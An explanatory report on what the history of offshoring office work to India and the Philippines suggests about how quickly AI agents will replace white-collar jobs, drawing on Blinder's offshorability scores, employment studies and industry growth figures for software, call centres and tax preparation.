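# What past outsourcing waves reveal about how fast AI agents will replace office work

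## Why offshoring is a test case for AI agents

Offshoring means moving work to another country, usually one with lower wages. Manufacturers were doing it by the 1960s. From the 1990s, companies in the United States, Britain and other rich countries did the same with office work. They had people in India, the Philippines and elsewhere answer customers' calls, keep accounts and write software, and dealt with them almost entirely by phone and computer. Vendors now offer AI agents for much the same jobs. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Firms have had some thirty years of cheap remote labor, and how they handled it is evidence of how fast they will adopt AI agents and what will slow adoption.

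Outsourcing and offshoring are different, though people often treat them as the same thing. *Offshoring, Reshoring, and the Evolving Geography of Jobs* (Broecke, 2024), an OECD working paper, distinguishes them by who owns the unit that does the work and where that unit is located. Outsourcing means paying another company, in any country, to do work that a firm did or could do itself. Offshoring means moving work to another country, whether to an outside supplier or to the firm's own office there.

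| | At home | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | Ordinary in-house work | Offshoring to a captive centre |
| An outside supplier | Domestic outsourcing | Outsourcing and offshoring at once |

*Offshoring of Services* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), uses payroll to illustrate offshoring. An American company that stops running its own payroll can buy the service from a foreign supplier or hand the work to its own foreign affiliate, and GAO counts both as offshoring. A firm's own office in a lower-wage country is a captive centre, which companies now often call a global capability centre. The outside suppliers belong to the business process outsourcing (BPO) industry, which runs clients' call centres, bookkeeping, claims handling and similar office work.

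Not everyone uses these definitions. GAO's *Current Government Data Provide Limited Insight into Offshoring of Services* (2004) warned that offshoring had no commonly accepted definition. Some people even used the word for a company that opened an office overseas without cutting any jobs at home. Two counts of "offshored jobs" may therefore be counts of different things.

### What went abroad

Customers noticed offshoring through call centres. Srivastava and Theodore, in *Offshoring call centres*, list customer support, claims processing and market research among the services that left the United States, with business process outsourcing (BPO) companies in the lead. Many large firms instead built their own (captive) centres. *The Next Wave of Globalization* (Dossani and Kenney, 2006), which draws on three rounds of interviews with managers in India, reports that American Express set up the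 first foreign back office there in 1993. British Airways and General Electric followed within four years, and Dell opened an Indian call centre in 2001. A new call centre worker in an Indian city earned about $2,400 a year at the time. A 2006 GAO review found that the food stamp and welfare work US states sent abroad was also mostly customer service, such as call centres.

Accounting firms began by offshoring dull work. *Beyond Labor Arbitrage* (Kataria, 2026) lists data entry and preliminary tax preparation among the tasks that American accounting firms gave to teams in cheaper regions. Companies also moved their own payroll and supplier payments. One large US technology firm interviewed by Dossani and Kenney started its Indian office on data entry in 2001, and a year later its staff were working out how to resolve problems with vendor payments. Tax returns suited the time difference because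 preparers in India worked while the Americans slept, and they could send back a file in two or three days in the busy season. In 2005, the Journal of Accountancy reported on a New York firm that tried this with about 150 individual returns, then increased that to about 600, out of roughly 4,000.

Software went abroad earlier than either, though at first the programmers travelled to the client. In 1974 the American computer maker Burroughs asked its Indian sales agent, Tata Consultancy Services, for people to install software at a US client (Dossani and Kenney 2008, *Implications of Globalization for Software Engineering*). In the 1980s the Unix operating system and the desktop workstation became common standards, so programmers no longer needed to know what brand of machine the client owned. Indian firms began to write whole programs at home, while foreign partners kept the design and the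 specification. Late in the 1990s American companies also hired them for the tedious repair of old code before the year 2000. Programming fell from 90 per cent of Indian software exports in 1995 to 60 per cent about a decade later, as maintenance, product development and contract research grew. But the division of labour was still visible in 2003, when India had about 16 per cent of the world market for developing applications and under 1 per cent of the market for consulting, where somebody has to understand what the client wants.

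These three kinds of work had much in common. GAO's 2004 report summarised the features that earlier studies had identified as necessary for moving a function successfully: a high information content that could be standardised and digitised, steps that could be separated and written down, and no need to meet the customer face to face. Much office work lacked these features until managers changed it. Dossani and Kenney describe how the "reengineering" fashion of the 1990s led companies to break their processes into steps with clean handover points, just as standard software packages were replacing home-made systems that only insiders could operate. Scanned documents and a glut of fibre-optic cable then made it possible to send the work abroad. Much of the preparation for offshoring therefore happened at home and for other reasons.

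### The argument for the comparison

Offshoring gave firms cheap access to general intelligence through a screen, which is also what the sellers of AI agents promise. Offshore workers could read, reason, ask questions and learn the job, yet firms kept most of their office work at home. A shortage of intelligence is a poor explanation for that, so something else held the work back, and it may hold back agents as well. In this report, "adoption friction" means anything that delays a change in who does the work, or reduces the savings from it, other than the ability of the worker or machine.

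The industry itself compares AI agents to offshoring. EY's *Onshore, offshore, agent* presents agents to companies as a third kind of workforce. In LeadDev's *Is “agent-shoring” the end of software team offshoring?* (2026), the head of an AI company calls agents "the new offshore" and says they are cheaper than traditional offshoring. EY and the executive both have something to sell, so their claims are mainly evidence of how vendors market agents.

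*Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, by the essayist Gwern (2024), gives a more careful version. It is written for people who tried AI models, found no use that saved them time, and concluded that the models were too stupid. Gwern suggests checking that conclusion by asking, "could you outsource it to a human being who worked for free?" This helper is as bright as anyone but has amnesia, knows nothing of your context and can reach you only by email. If you would still not hand over the task, because explaining it and fixing the result would take longer than doing it yourself, then the obstacle cannot be the difference between human and artificial intelligence. Gwern suggests that readers who doubt this commit $1,000 a month to a remote assistant and see whether they find anything worth that much. Some agencies make new clients take a short course first, because so few people know how to use a remote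 assistant.

Gwern's own example is a short essay on why cats bite the person stroking them. Gwern valued it at about $100 and put the AI models' contribution at under 5 per cent of that. Gwern thought the models of the day could probably have written it from a one-sentence prompt if they had been connected to the right notes, the earlier essays and the house style. With that set-up, Gwern would have paid $100 each for perhaps ten pieces a month, but was actually spending about $50 a month. The example has aged, because those models are several generations old and coding agents can now edit a writer's files directly. But there is still a gap between what models can do and what people have set them up to do.

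Gwern then extends the point from one writer to whole organisations, arguing that they have few "AI-shaped holes" because any organisation that depended on help nobody could supply would have gone out of business long ago. Those that survived built themselves around people who work in the building, remember last year and learn from colleagues. Fitting a new kind of worker into such a place can mean reorganising it against the wishes of staff whose jobs depend on the present arrangement, so the amount of work people hand to AI is a poor measure of what AI can do. Gwern adds that a model may be nearly useless to a professional until it can replace that professional outright.

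A "no" on the free-human test means that friction is the obstacle, but a "yes" leaves open whether an AI model is good enough for the task. The warning about low use is also right, but anyone who accepts it can explain away any amount of disappointing adoption, so claims about capability need support from direct tests of the models on the work.

The claim that organisations have little work a remote stranger could do is weaker, at least for large companies. A lone essayist has to explain a task that will be done only ten times a month, whereas a bank with a million similar calls a year can write the instructions once and spread the cost over all of them. The BPO industry exists because big organisations had work that a remote stranger could do, or could redesign their work to make that possible. Managers told Dossani and Kenney that cheaper labour saved 20 to 50 per cent, and that consolidating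 and redesigning the work saved a further 20 to 30 per cent. The tasks that best fit a worker with no context are the ones that firms sent abroad years ago, so agents should most easily replace office work in Manila and Bangalore, and the work that stayed in New York or London may be harder to automate. IESE's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* (2026) likewise raises the possibility that AI will reverse the flow of routine service jobs to poorer countries.

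Agents also differ from offshore workers in ways that weaken some of the frictions that slowed offshoring and strengthen others. Each friction therefore needs its own comparison, and no single figure from the offshoring years applies to agents without adjustment.

### Three views of the pace

Forecasts of what AI will do to office work differ widely. In *The AI Labor Debate*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tawil (2026) sorts forecasters into three loose camps.

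People alarmed about AI expect it to take over a large share of white-collar work within about a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear in one to five years. This view is right only if models can do nearly all the tasks in most office jobs, employers switch to them quickly, and too few new jobs appear for the people who lose theirs.

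The patient camp thinks the same changes will take several decades, if not longer. Its best-known members are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal technology", and Tawil also places the economist Daron Acemoglu in it. They doubt that models can handle long and complicated work or that firms can rely on them, because if a system is right 99 times in 100, someone may still have to check all 100. They also point out that companies reorganise slowly. Factories took more than forty years to rearrange their floors around electric power. Still, many in this camp concede that some occupations will shrink a lot within fifteen years, and Tawil gives customer service as an example.

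Optimists expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. Some, like the investor Marc Andreessen, trust markets to bring this about. Economists such as David Autor think it could happen, depending on how societies choose to use the technology.

Tawil traces the disagreement to two disputes. The first is over how fast AI improves and how much the barriers to adoption matter, and the second is over how many new jobs will appear and how soon. Offshoring bears most directly on the barriers. Some researchers describe future AI systems as "drop-in remote workers", and offshoring shows what happened when companies could hire human remote workers. Dossani and Kenney heard that moving a job was difficult, partly because staff at home were hostile to the people sent to learn it from them. The comparison does not isolate these barriers perfectly, because offshore staff varied in skill and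 some struggled with language or local knowledge. But nobody doubted that they could think, so the comparison largely sets aside the question of whether AI is capable enough, which is what people who expect fast and slow replacement disagree about most.

The offshoring record is unlikely to settle which camp is right. Tawil notes that the camps' predictions can overlap or come true in sequence, with years of slow adoption followed by a sudden change once a research breakthrough removes the main obstacles.

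### Four quantities

To get from a cheap worker to a forecast, one needs four numbers.

The first question is how much work someone far away, or a machine, could do at all. For offshoring, researchers score occupations by how easily people could do them from abroad, which they call offshorability. In the estimates Broecke collected, 11 to 38 per cent of jobs are offshorable, depending on the period and on each researcher's assumptions. These estimates don't predict how many jobs will move, as the economist Alan Blinder warned about his own.

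Then there is speed: how much of the eligible work changes hands each year.

The surviving saving is what remains of the wage gap after the client has paid for everything the new arrangement requires. The two most important items are coordination cost, which is the time and money spent specifying, handing over, explaining and managing work done elsewhere, and verification cost, which is the cost of checking whether the delivered work is right. In the early 2000s, a junior accountant at a large American firm earned $36,000 to $42,000 and one in India less than $9,000, a gap of at least 75 per cent. The Indian software industry's own association promised clients a total saving of at least 40 per cent, so even by its account a good part of the wage gap could be lost to other costs.

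Finally, pass-through is the share of a supplier's cost saving that reaches the client as a lower price. A supplier with few competitors can keep most of the saving.

Multiplying the four gives a rough idea of how far the average price of office work should fall. Suppose that a quarter of the work is eligible, that half of the eligible part has moved after some years, that the surviving saving is 40 per cent, and that suppliers pass on half of it. (The figures for movement and pass-through are invented for the illustration.) Then

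0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.025,

so a worker who costs 75 per cent less has lowered the average price by 2.5 per cent. For a single call centre contract the eligible share may be close to one, and the fall correspondingly larger. For the price of office work in general to collapse, all four numbers have to be high within the same few years. The sum does leave out one route to lower prices: a supplier who fears losing a contract to an agent may offer a discount before any work has moved at all.

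## Forecasts of white-collar offshoring and what happened to the jobs

Offshoring was a big political subject in the United States in 2004. Amiti and Wei (2009), in *Does Service Offshoring Lead to Job Losses?*, counted 2,850 news reports that used the word between January and the presidential election that November. Many of the job estimates in those reports came from consultants. Forrester Research predicted that the country would lose about 3.4 million service jobs to offshoring by 2015, a small share of a workforce of more than 140 million. The Princeton economist Alan Blinder looked further ahead and asked how many jobs people abroad could do at all.

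### How Blinder scored occupations

Blinder first estimated, in a 2006 magazine article, that 42 to 56 million U.S. jobs might be offshored. That estimate sorted jobs by industry. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder 2007) sorted them by occupation instead, because one industry, such as health care, can employ both nurses and people who type up medical records. Blinder and a research assistant used O*NET, a database of what people do in each American job, and split some mixed occupations to get a list of 817.

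They asked up to three questions about each job. The first was whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States, as a dentist does. If so, the job scored 0 to 25 and Blinder treated it as immune to offshoring. If not, they asked whether the worker had to be near the rest of the team. Jobs that didn't require this, such as editing, scored 76 to 100. For jobs that did, such as factory work, they asked whether the whole team could leave the country. Those jobs scored 51 to 75 if it could and 26 to 50 if it couldn't. Within each band, they read the task lists and gave lower scores to jobs that involved personal contact. Financial analysts, who mostly handle data, got 76, while sales managers, who depend on relationships and persuasion, got 26.

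| Occupation | Blinder's score | US jobs in 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 100 | 389,090 |
| Data entry keyers | 100 | 296,700 |
| Telemarketers | 95 | 400,860 |
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 84 | 1,815,340 |
| Software engineers | 74 | 776,700 |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | 51 | 217,700 |
| File clerks | 50 | 229,830 |
| Sales managers | 26 | 317,970 |

Blinder gave child care workers an offshorability score of 0. No single score suited customer service representatives, because some work by phone and others travel to meet clients. He therefore split the occupation into quarters, scored three of them 94, 70 and 38, and classed the fourth as immune to offshoring.

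Blinder's estimate of how many jobs are offshorable depends on the cutoff score. A cutoff of 51 gives 28.9 million jobs, or 22 per cent of American employment in 2004, while a cutoff of 26 gives 37.8 million, or 29 per cent. Blinder thought the share that might become offshorable within "a decade or two" of ordinary technical progress was more likely to be in the upper half of that range.

Blinder expected only a fraction of these jobs to leave, just as the United States still had steel and textile workers after decades of foreign competition, but he did not forecast how many. The scores only rank the jobs, so a score of 95 does not mean a 95 per cent chance of moving.

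Blinder's scores are not very reliable even as a ranking. He hired a human resources professional to score the same occupations independently, and the two agreed on whether a job could move at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73 per cent. Blinder reports a kappa coefficient (agreement beyond what chance would produce) of 0.79, but applying the formula in the paper's footnote to its table gives about 0.44. Where both thought a job could move, their rankings had a correlation of 0.38. A mechanical ranking built from five O*NET measures of personal contact had a lower correlation with Blinder's, at 0.16, although it rated telemarketing as hard to move.

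If employers can credibly threaten to move jobs abroad, pay might fall before any jobs leave. Blinder found that occupations scoring 86 or more for offshorability paid about 14 per cent less than those near the bottom of the offshorable range, after allowing for education. But when Blinder and the economist Alan Krueger later surveyed workers directly about their earnings and how offshorable their jobs were, they found no correlation between the two, according to Liu and Trefler (2017) in *A Sorted Tale of Globalization*.

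### Checking the scores against job counts

The libertarian Cato Institute made an early check of 22 occupations from Blinder's paper and found that employment had grown in 18 of them between 2002 and 2005, with total employment up 7.7 per cent. This is weak evidence, because three years is a short time to test a claim about the next ten or twenty, and those years came before the paper. Cato also called the 22 the most offshorable major occupations, but Blinder had listed them because they were the largest. They included stock clerks, who scored 34 for offshorability.

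A better test became possible once a decade of data was available. Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, compared Blinder's scores with job growth in 414 occupations, using the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the US Census Bureau. If offshoring had been destroying American jobs on a large scale, the high-scoring occupations should have grown more slowly than the rest. Ozimek found no statistically significant relationship between the scores and job growth, with or without weighting occupations by size, and with or without the jobs Blinder had called immune.

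Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* quotes the raw counts that Ben Casselman of the New York Times reported. Ozimek had data for 26 of the occupations in Blinder's top band. Over the decade, 15 of them gained jobs and 11 lost jobs, for a net loss of fewer than 200,000. Data entry jobs declined, for instance, while the number of actuaries kept growing. The next band down, which also includes most factory work, gained more than 1.5 million jobs.

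Ozimek did find that more people were doing the high-scoring jobs from home. The share of the whole workforce working at home rose from 3.3 per cent in 2000 to 5.2 per cent in 2017, and over the decade to 2017 it rose most in the occupations Blinder had scored highest. Ozimek was then chief economist at Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers, which had an interest in showing that firms were embracing remote American workers. But the home-working figures come from the Census Bureau, and Blinder largely accepted the point. In remarks to the New York Times that Governing reprinted, Blinder admitted to having "missed the boat" by assuming that the wage gap would send the work to India rather than South Dakota. Blinder said that moving the work had other costs that people weren't thinking about much at the time. Those costs are adoption frictions. Blinder had a reasonable idea of which work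 could be done remotely, but the wage gap was a poor guide to where it would go.

Ozimek's comparison does not show how many jobs there would have been without offshoring. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and rising demand would have increased that to 130,000. If 20,000 of those jobs go to India instead, the survey records 110,000 and the occupation counts as one that grew. This could have happened in computing, where demand was rising quickly and offshorability scores were high. The opposite error is also possible, because software can shrink a data entry department that never sent a job abroad. The comparison is therefore good evidence that offshoring did not eliminate tens of millions of jobs, but poor evidence on whether it eliminated a few hundred thousand or a couple of million. Forrester's forecast is hard to assess for the same reason, and Blinder wrote in 2007 that nobody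 knew how many jobs had already moved offshore.

### Trade in both directions

The trade economist Richard Baldwin, writing on VoxEU, accepted Blinder's numbers but disputed readers' assumption that low-wage countries would sell services to rich ones and buy little back. Trade in similar products usually runs both ways, because firms are good at particular things whatever their country's wage level. When trade in cars opened within Europe, some French carmakers lost out to German ones and others thrived. Baldwin pointed out that the United States sold more computing and business services to the world than it bought, and that this surplus had persisted while imports grew.

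This is a good reason not to count all 30 million offshorable jobs as lost. It is less comforting for the people in those jobs, since a surplus earned by consultants and software designers doesn't help a laid-off claims clerk. The reasoning also applies poorly to AI agents. A country that exports office work spends some of what it earns on imports, but an agent earns nothing for itself, so any new demand has to come from its owners or from clients who spend what they saved.

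### Estimates of offshoring's own effect

Economists have looked at whether employment fell more where imports of services rose more. Amiti and Wei did this for American manufacturers between 1992 and 2000. No official source records which industry imports which services, so they had to estimate the amounts. In 2000, business services made up about 12 per cent of the average manufacturer's inputs, and the United States imported 2.2 per cent of the business services it used. Multiplying the two gives an estimate for imported business services of roughly 0.3 per cent of those inputs.

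With manufacturing divided into 450 industries, Amiti and Wei estimated that the growth in service offshoring had cut total manufacturing employment by about 0.4 per cent. When they grouped the same firms into 96 broader industries, the effect disappeared. They attribute this to workers finding jobs in related industries, though coarser data also make a small effect harder to detect. The benefits look larger, as *Service Offshoring and Productivity* (Amiti and Wei, 2009) credits service offshoring with around 10 per cent of the growth in manufacturing labour productivity over those years. But their data stop in 2000, a year before Dell opened its Indian call centre, and leave out the banks and insurers that sent so much office work abroad.

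Crinò (2007), in *Service Offshoring and White-Collar Employment*, studied 58 white-collar occupations across 144 industries from 1997 to 2002. Over that period, imported services rose from 2.5 to 5.4 per cent of inputs. (Crinò's measure covers more kinds of service than Amiti and Wei's, so the levels are not comparable.) Crinò estimated that the increase in offshoring after 1997 raised 2002 employment in highly skilled white-collar jobs by 2 per cent, and lowered it by 0.1 per cent in medium-skilled jobs and 0.4 per cent in low-skilled ones.

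These averages combine opposite effects, because at every skill level offshoring tended to reduce employment in routine work that needs no face-to-face contact and raise it in complex work that is hard to move abroad. The United States lost almost 1.5 million white-collar jobs during those five years, which included a recession. By these estimates, offshoring accounts for very little of that loss. Crinò (2010), the journal version under the same title, extended the data to 2006 and again found that the effects favoured skilled work.

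Runjuan Liu and Daniel Trefler studied individual people instead of industries. They used the US Current Population Survey, which interviews many of the same households a year apart, to see whether people in occupations facing growing service imports from China and India were more likely to change occupation or lose a job. *Much Ado About Nothing* (Liu and Trefler, 2008) found that the net effect of this trade was tiny and, if anything, good for American workers, but Liu and Trefler later changed their minds.

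Their 2017 paper, which they say supersedes the earlier one, separates moves to better-paid occupations from moves to worse-paid ones. Over ten years, rising service imports increased downward moves by 16 per cent and the chance of becoming unemployed by almost one percentage point, enough to raise white-collar unemployment from 3.0 to 3.9 per cent. Average earnings fell by only 2.3 per cent, but people who moved down lost 15 per cent and those who became unemployed lost 43. Service exports had no significant effect on any of these outcomes, which weakens Baldwin's reassurance as it applies to individual workers.

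In the published version of their paper, Liu and Trefler (2019) describe the data as covering trade between unaffiliated parties. That excludes work American firms sent to their own subsidiaries abroad, so the full effect of offshoring may have been larger than estimated.

These results are compatible with Ozimek's, because an occupation can keep growing while more of the people in it are pushed out, if employers are hiring others for different work under the same title. Job totals alone would not have shown most of the harm that Liu and Trefler found.

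### Four occupations since 2000

Programming is the occupation where employment looks most like it collapsed. The US had 689,000 full-time programmers in 2000 and 485,000 in 2007, according to *Employed full time*, a household survey series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on FRED. Most of the fall came by 2003, during the dot-com bust. The number then rose from 492,000 in 2003 to 540,000 in 2006, while India's software exporters were expanding fast. The latest FRED figures are 325,000 for 2024 and 352,000 for 2025, about half the 2000 level.

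The government's survey of employers shows a much steeper drop, from the 389,090 programmers Blinder used for 2004 to 109,870 in May 2024, according to *Computer Programmers salary*, a web page that republishes the official figures. The household survey counted about three times as many programmers in 2024, even though it included only full-time workers. The gap suggests that employers now classify many people who write code under another title, most likely software developer.

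The number of software developers, formerly classified as software engineers, has grown since Blinder counted 776,700 in 2004. The Cato Institute found that the number of programmers fell by 68,000 between 2002 and 2005, while four other computer occupations on Blinder's list gained about 210,000 jobs. This resembles Crinò's finding, with routine coding shrinking at home as design work grew. Some of the decline in programmers is surely due to offshoring and some to relabelling, but the counts alone can't separate the two. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that programmer employment will fall a further 6 per cent between 2024 and 2034.

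Bookkeepers were by far the largest occupation in Blinder's top band, with 1.8 million jobs. There are fewer bookkeepers now, but headcounts alone don't show whether the work went to offshore workers or to accounting software.

Customer service representatives did best. Blinder's appendix implies that America had about 2.07 million of them in 2004, and *Customer Service Representatives salary*, which reproduces the official figures, gives 2.73 million for May 2024. Data USA, which counts them on a different basis, shows a 23 per cent rise between 2014 and 2024. American employers added these jobs even though they could have hired workers in the Philippines for a fraction of the wage.

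The number then fell by 130,180, or 4.8 per cent, in the year to May 2025, as the Daily Herald reported from the official release. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the occupation will shrink by 5 per cent over the whole decade from 2025 to 2035, only slightly more than it shrank in that one year. One year's change in a survey like this can be noise. Still, the Bureau attributes the expected decline to automation, in a passage that Contact Center Pipeline (2025) quotes. The Bureau's examples include self-service systems, which firms were using long before AI agents.

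### From offshorability to AI exposure

Researchers now score occupations for exposure to AI much as Blinder scored them for offshoring. They judge whether a model could do, or help with, each task in a job. Like Blinder's scores, theirs estimate how much work could be moved, but not whether employers will move it. Blinder's scores depended on what a person can do over a phone line, which is fairly stable, whereas a list of what AI can do is out of date within months.

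Jobs with high offshorability scores did go on to change, but usually because the same kind of worker began doing them from home. High AI exposure could likewise mean that an accountant works with an agent or is replaced by one, and the score is the same in both cases. Some forecasters go further and predict demand for workers. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Turning Back the Clock on the Job Market?* (2026) describes researchers who used language models to analyse nearly 200 years of data on inventions and jobs, and who expect AI to shift relative demand away from white-collar work within five to ten years. Predicting jobs from exposure requires an assumption about how readily employers will adopt the technology, and people got that assumption wrong about offshoring to India.

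AI exposure may be predicting hiring better than offshorability predicted job growth. Goldman Sachs economists quoted in the Daily Herald found that job openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI could replace workers, and had fallen more gradually in those where AI mainly helps workers or matters less.

White-collar employment as a whole has also declined. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that the main office industries gained an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019 but lost an average of 191,000 a year over the latest three years. AI cannot be the whole explanation, because the decline was under way by early 2023, before agents could do much office work, and many firms had overhired during the pandemic.

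The white-collar downturn has also come while the economy was growing strongly, and Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) raises the possibility of much heavier losses in the next recession. The precedent it gives is American manufacturing, where the 2001 recession, trade with China and offshoring together caused employment to plunge.

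## How fast call centre, accounting and software work moved abroad

Blinder's scores ranked the work that could leave America but didn't show when it would leave. The best evidence on timing comes from India and the Philippines, where central banks and trade associations counted the staff and export earnings of the new industries. Their counts include work that nobody had done before as well as work that moved, and the associations had an interest in making their industries look big.

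### Software

India exported $100 million of software in 1989–90 and $6.3 billion in 2000–01, according to *Indian Software Industry Development in International and National Development Perspective* (Kumar, 2001). Exports grew by an average of 46 per cent a year over those eleven years.

In 1988, Indian programmers did 90 per cent of this work in clients' offices abroad, because the alternative was to ship tapes or disks and pay heavy import duties on them. Desai (2003), in *The Dynamics of the Indian Information Technology Industry*, credits two changes in the early 1990s with moving the work to India. A state-owned company began to offer satellite links, and the government dropped import licences for computers. Programmers in India could then use the same machines as their clients and send the work back at once. The internet later gave smaller firms a similar connection over a telephone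 line.

Clients still needed persuading. One supplier moved its team out of the client's office to a building across the road, showed that the distance did no harm, and only then moved the team to India.

Off-site work rose from 10 per cent of exports in 1988 to 44 per cent in 2000–01, and the Reserve Bank of India put it at 90 per cent in 2023–24. The rise from 10 to 90 per cent therefore took up to 35 years. The Reserve Bank's figure also includes back-office work, which suppliers can do almost entirely from India. But even if all the remaining on-site work in 2024–25 was in computer services, about 86 per cent of computer services would still be off-site.

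Year 2000 repairs brought the Indian software industry extra work, though estimates of how much differ. Kumar attributes 16.5 per cent of 1998–99 exports to the repairs, Tech Monitor gives 21 per cent, and a table that domain-b reprinted implies more than a quarter. All three seem to rely on Nasscom, the industry's association. Exports rose by 51 per cent in 1999–2000 and 57 per cent the year after, although many people had expected a slump when the repairs ended. Kumar argues that the repairs had introduced Indian firms to new clients and given the firms a chance to show what they could do. The deadline probably helped too, because companies that might have spent years considering an Indian supplier had to find programmers before January 2000.

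For most of the 1990s, Indian suppliers worried most about keeping their programmers. In 1995 a programmer earned about five times as much in the United States as in India. Desai estimates that Indian programmers received about 307,000 temporary American work visas in five years around the turn of the century, while Indian IT firms employed 192,000 programmers at home in March 2002. Some of the visa holders worked for Indian firms. Suppliers coped by recruiting on engineering campuses, training graduates as programmers within weeks, and documenting each job so that a replacement could take over halfway through. They could also afford to raise pay, since among companies with published accounts, wages were 21 per cent of revenue in 2000–01 and net profit was 23 per cent.

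When the American technology boom ended, the shortage was of customers instead. Export growth roughly halved in 2001–02 and campus recruiting almost stopped.

India's IT industry, including back-office work, employed around 285,000 people in 1999–2000 and just over a million in 2004–05, according to Macroscan's *IT-Services as Locomotive*. Ministers told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, that the total was 2.30 million in 2009–10. Nasscom (2020) put it at 4.36 million, and Nasscom estimated 5.8 million for the year to March 2025.

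### Call centres

Call centres need clear phone lines throughout the working day, so cheap telephone capacity mattered even more to them than to software firms. The Philippine government deregulated telecommunications in 1987, and total investment in the sector rose almost sixfold between 1992 and 1999, according to the Institute for Labor Studies' *Information and Communication Technology and Decent Work* (2004). Rodolfo's *Sustaining Philippine Advantage in Business Process Outsourcing* (2005) credits falling telecoms costs with making offshore services worth buying.

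Philippine call centres employed 65,006 people in 2004 and 329,597 in 2010. These figures come from *Results of the 2010 Survey of Information Technology-Business Process Outsourcing (IT-BPO) Services*, by the central bank's Department of Economic Statistics. Employment grew by an average of 31 per cent a year, ranging from about 10 to 60 per cent in individual years. India's back-office industry, which includes call centres, grew at a similar pace, from 316,000 staff in 2004–05 to 553,000 two years later, according to Nasscom's *Indian ITES-BPO Industry* (2007).

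Growth in the Indian industry then slowed. CEIC's *India IT Industry Revenue* shows revenue quadrupling from $8.7 billion in 2007 to $34.8 billion in 2019, or 12 per cent a year. Nasscom's estimate of $54.6 billion for 2025 implies growth of about 8 per cent a year after 2019.

Contact centres and related business services in the Philippines employed 1.68 million people in 2025, according to Newsbytes.PH's *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion* (2026). That category is wider than the central bank's because it includes finance and personnel work. Totals also vary widely by source, so growth rates are probably more reliable than totals. For 2021, the Philippine Statistics Authority found 849,058 workers in the whole outsourcing industry, while the trade association IBPAP gives a figure of 1.45 million in its *Industry Overview* (2026).

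The Institute for Labor Studies interviewed managers and workers at 12 call centres in 2004, and their answers give some idea of what determined how fast the work moved. Recruits needed excellent English and had to be willing to work shifts, but some employers took students without a degree. New staff trained in diction and the client's products. On average, the workers interviewed had been in their jobs for only 1.2 years, partly because the companies were only 3.4 years old.

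Jobs also came and went with contracts. Temporary staff usually worked on accounts that lasted one or two years, and one firm shrank from 122 workers to 31 after it lost a client.

In 2005, Rodolfo reported doubts about whether the country could supply enough skilled workers. Several years later, Oxford Business Group's *Looking to connect* reported that employers were still struggling to fill jobs. The central bank's figures are consistent with a shortage. Average annual pay in call centres rose from $5,099 in 2004 to $8,510 in 2010, although exchange rate changes affect the comparison.

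### Tax returns

Accounting firms started later and on a much smaller scale. The Washington Times (2004), citing the Associated Press, reported that Indian accountants had prepared 1,000 American tax returns in 2002 and 20,000 in 2003, and would prepare 150,000 to 200,000 in 2004. CNN Money (2003) reported 25,000 for the 2002 tax year and forecast that the number would quadruple. In *Tax outsourcing and the 2004 results*, the consultant Gary Boomer added up the suppliers' own numbers and got 112,500 returns for 2004, some of them Canadian. He also listed projected capacity of 400,000 for 2005.

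Scanning had made clients' papers easy to send, and a preparer in India could use the same tax software as one in Ohio. The Associated Press reported that a return cost as little as $75 to prepare in India and up to $150 in the United States. SurePrep, one of the suppliers, told CNN Money that firms would save $40,000 to $50,000 on every 100 returns. That is at least $400 per return, more than twice the Associated Press's top figure for preparing one in the United States, so it is best treated as a sales claim.

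Suppliers hired about 4 per cent of applicants and trained them for four to eight weeks before giving them real tax returns. They then had to find other work for them when the tax season ended in April. Boomer noted that people in the trade still called the outsourcing a "pilot project".

Most suppliers missed their targets the following year. According to Accounting Today's *Outsourcers remain optimistic despite missing growth targets*, CCH, an American tax software company that passed returns on to Indian suppliers, had projected capacity for 100,000 returns but handled about 30,000. Xpitax had projected 25,000 but handled roughly 15,000. Several suppliers blamed John Kerry, who had attacked outsourcing during the 2004 presidential campaign. Xpitax's chief executive said firms were waiting another year to see how others fared. New rules also required accountants to tell clients when someone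 outside the firm was preparing their returns.

Some customers had found the service didn't help. A Beverly Hills firm sent a few hundred forms and returns to India in its first year, fewer in the second and none in the third. It said the service worked well for clients with simple affairs, but that its own clients had complicated ones, and organising their papers and explaining them by phone or email took too much effort.

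The number of US tax returns prepared in India kept growing anyway. ValueNotes' *Shortage of accountants in the US* (2006) estimated that Indian preparers had handled as many as 360,000 that year and forecast at least 1.6 million for 2011. It put the potential at 22 million but predicted that accountants' reluctance would keep the actual number far lower. Americans filed about 148 million returns in 2006, according to CAinINDIA, so at most about one in 400 was prepared in India.

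Whether the industry ever reached 1.6 million is unclear, because these counts came from suppliers and consultants and not from tax authorities.

A second wave came in the 2020s, when American firms were again short of accountants. The nearest official measure of this is the Reserve Bank of India's figure for exports of finance, accounting, auditing, bookkeeping and tax services. These rose 12 per cent, from $7.3 billion in 2023–24 to $8.2 billion in 2024–25, while software and back-office exports as a whole grew by 7 per cent. The figures are only suggestive, because the category covers clients in every country and includes a good deal of ordinary corporate bookkeeping. A shortage of staff was behind the first wave too. Xpitax's chief executive told Accounting Today that firms outsourced mainly because they couldn't find enough people, and that cost came second.

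### Why accounting moved more slowly

Suppliers in all three trades could grow only as fast as they could recruit and train workers, but their customers differed greatly in size. A bank or phone company could move hundreds of jobs with one contract. The nine large call centres in the Institute for Labor Studies' sample averaged 912 workers. Tax returns were spread across thousands of accounting firms, and each firm had to decide for itself whether to send a few hundred returns abroad.

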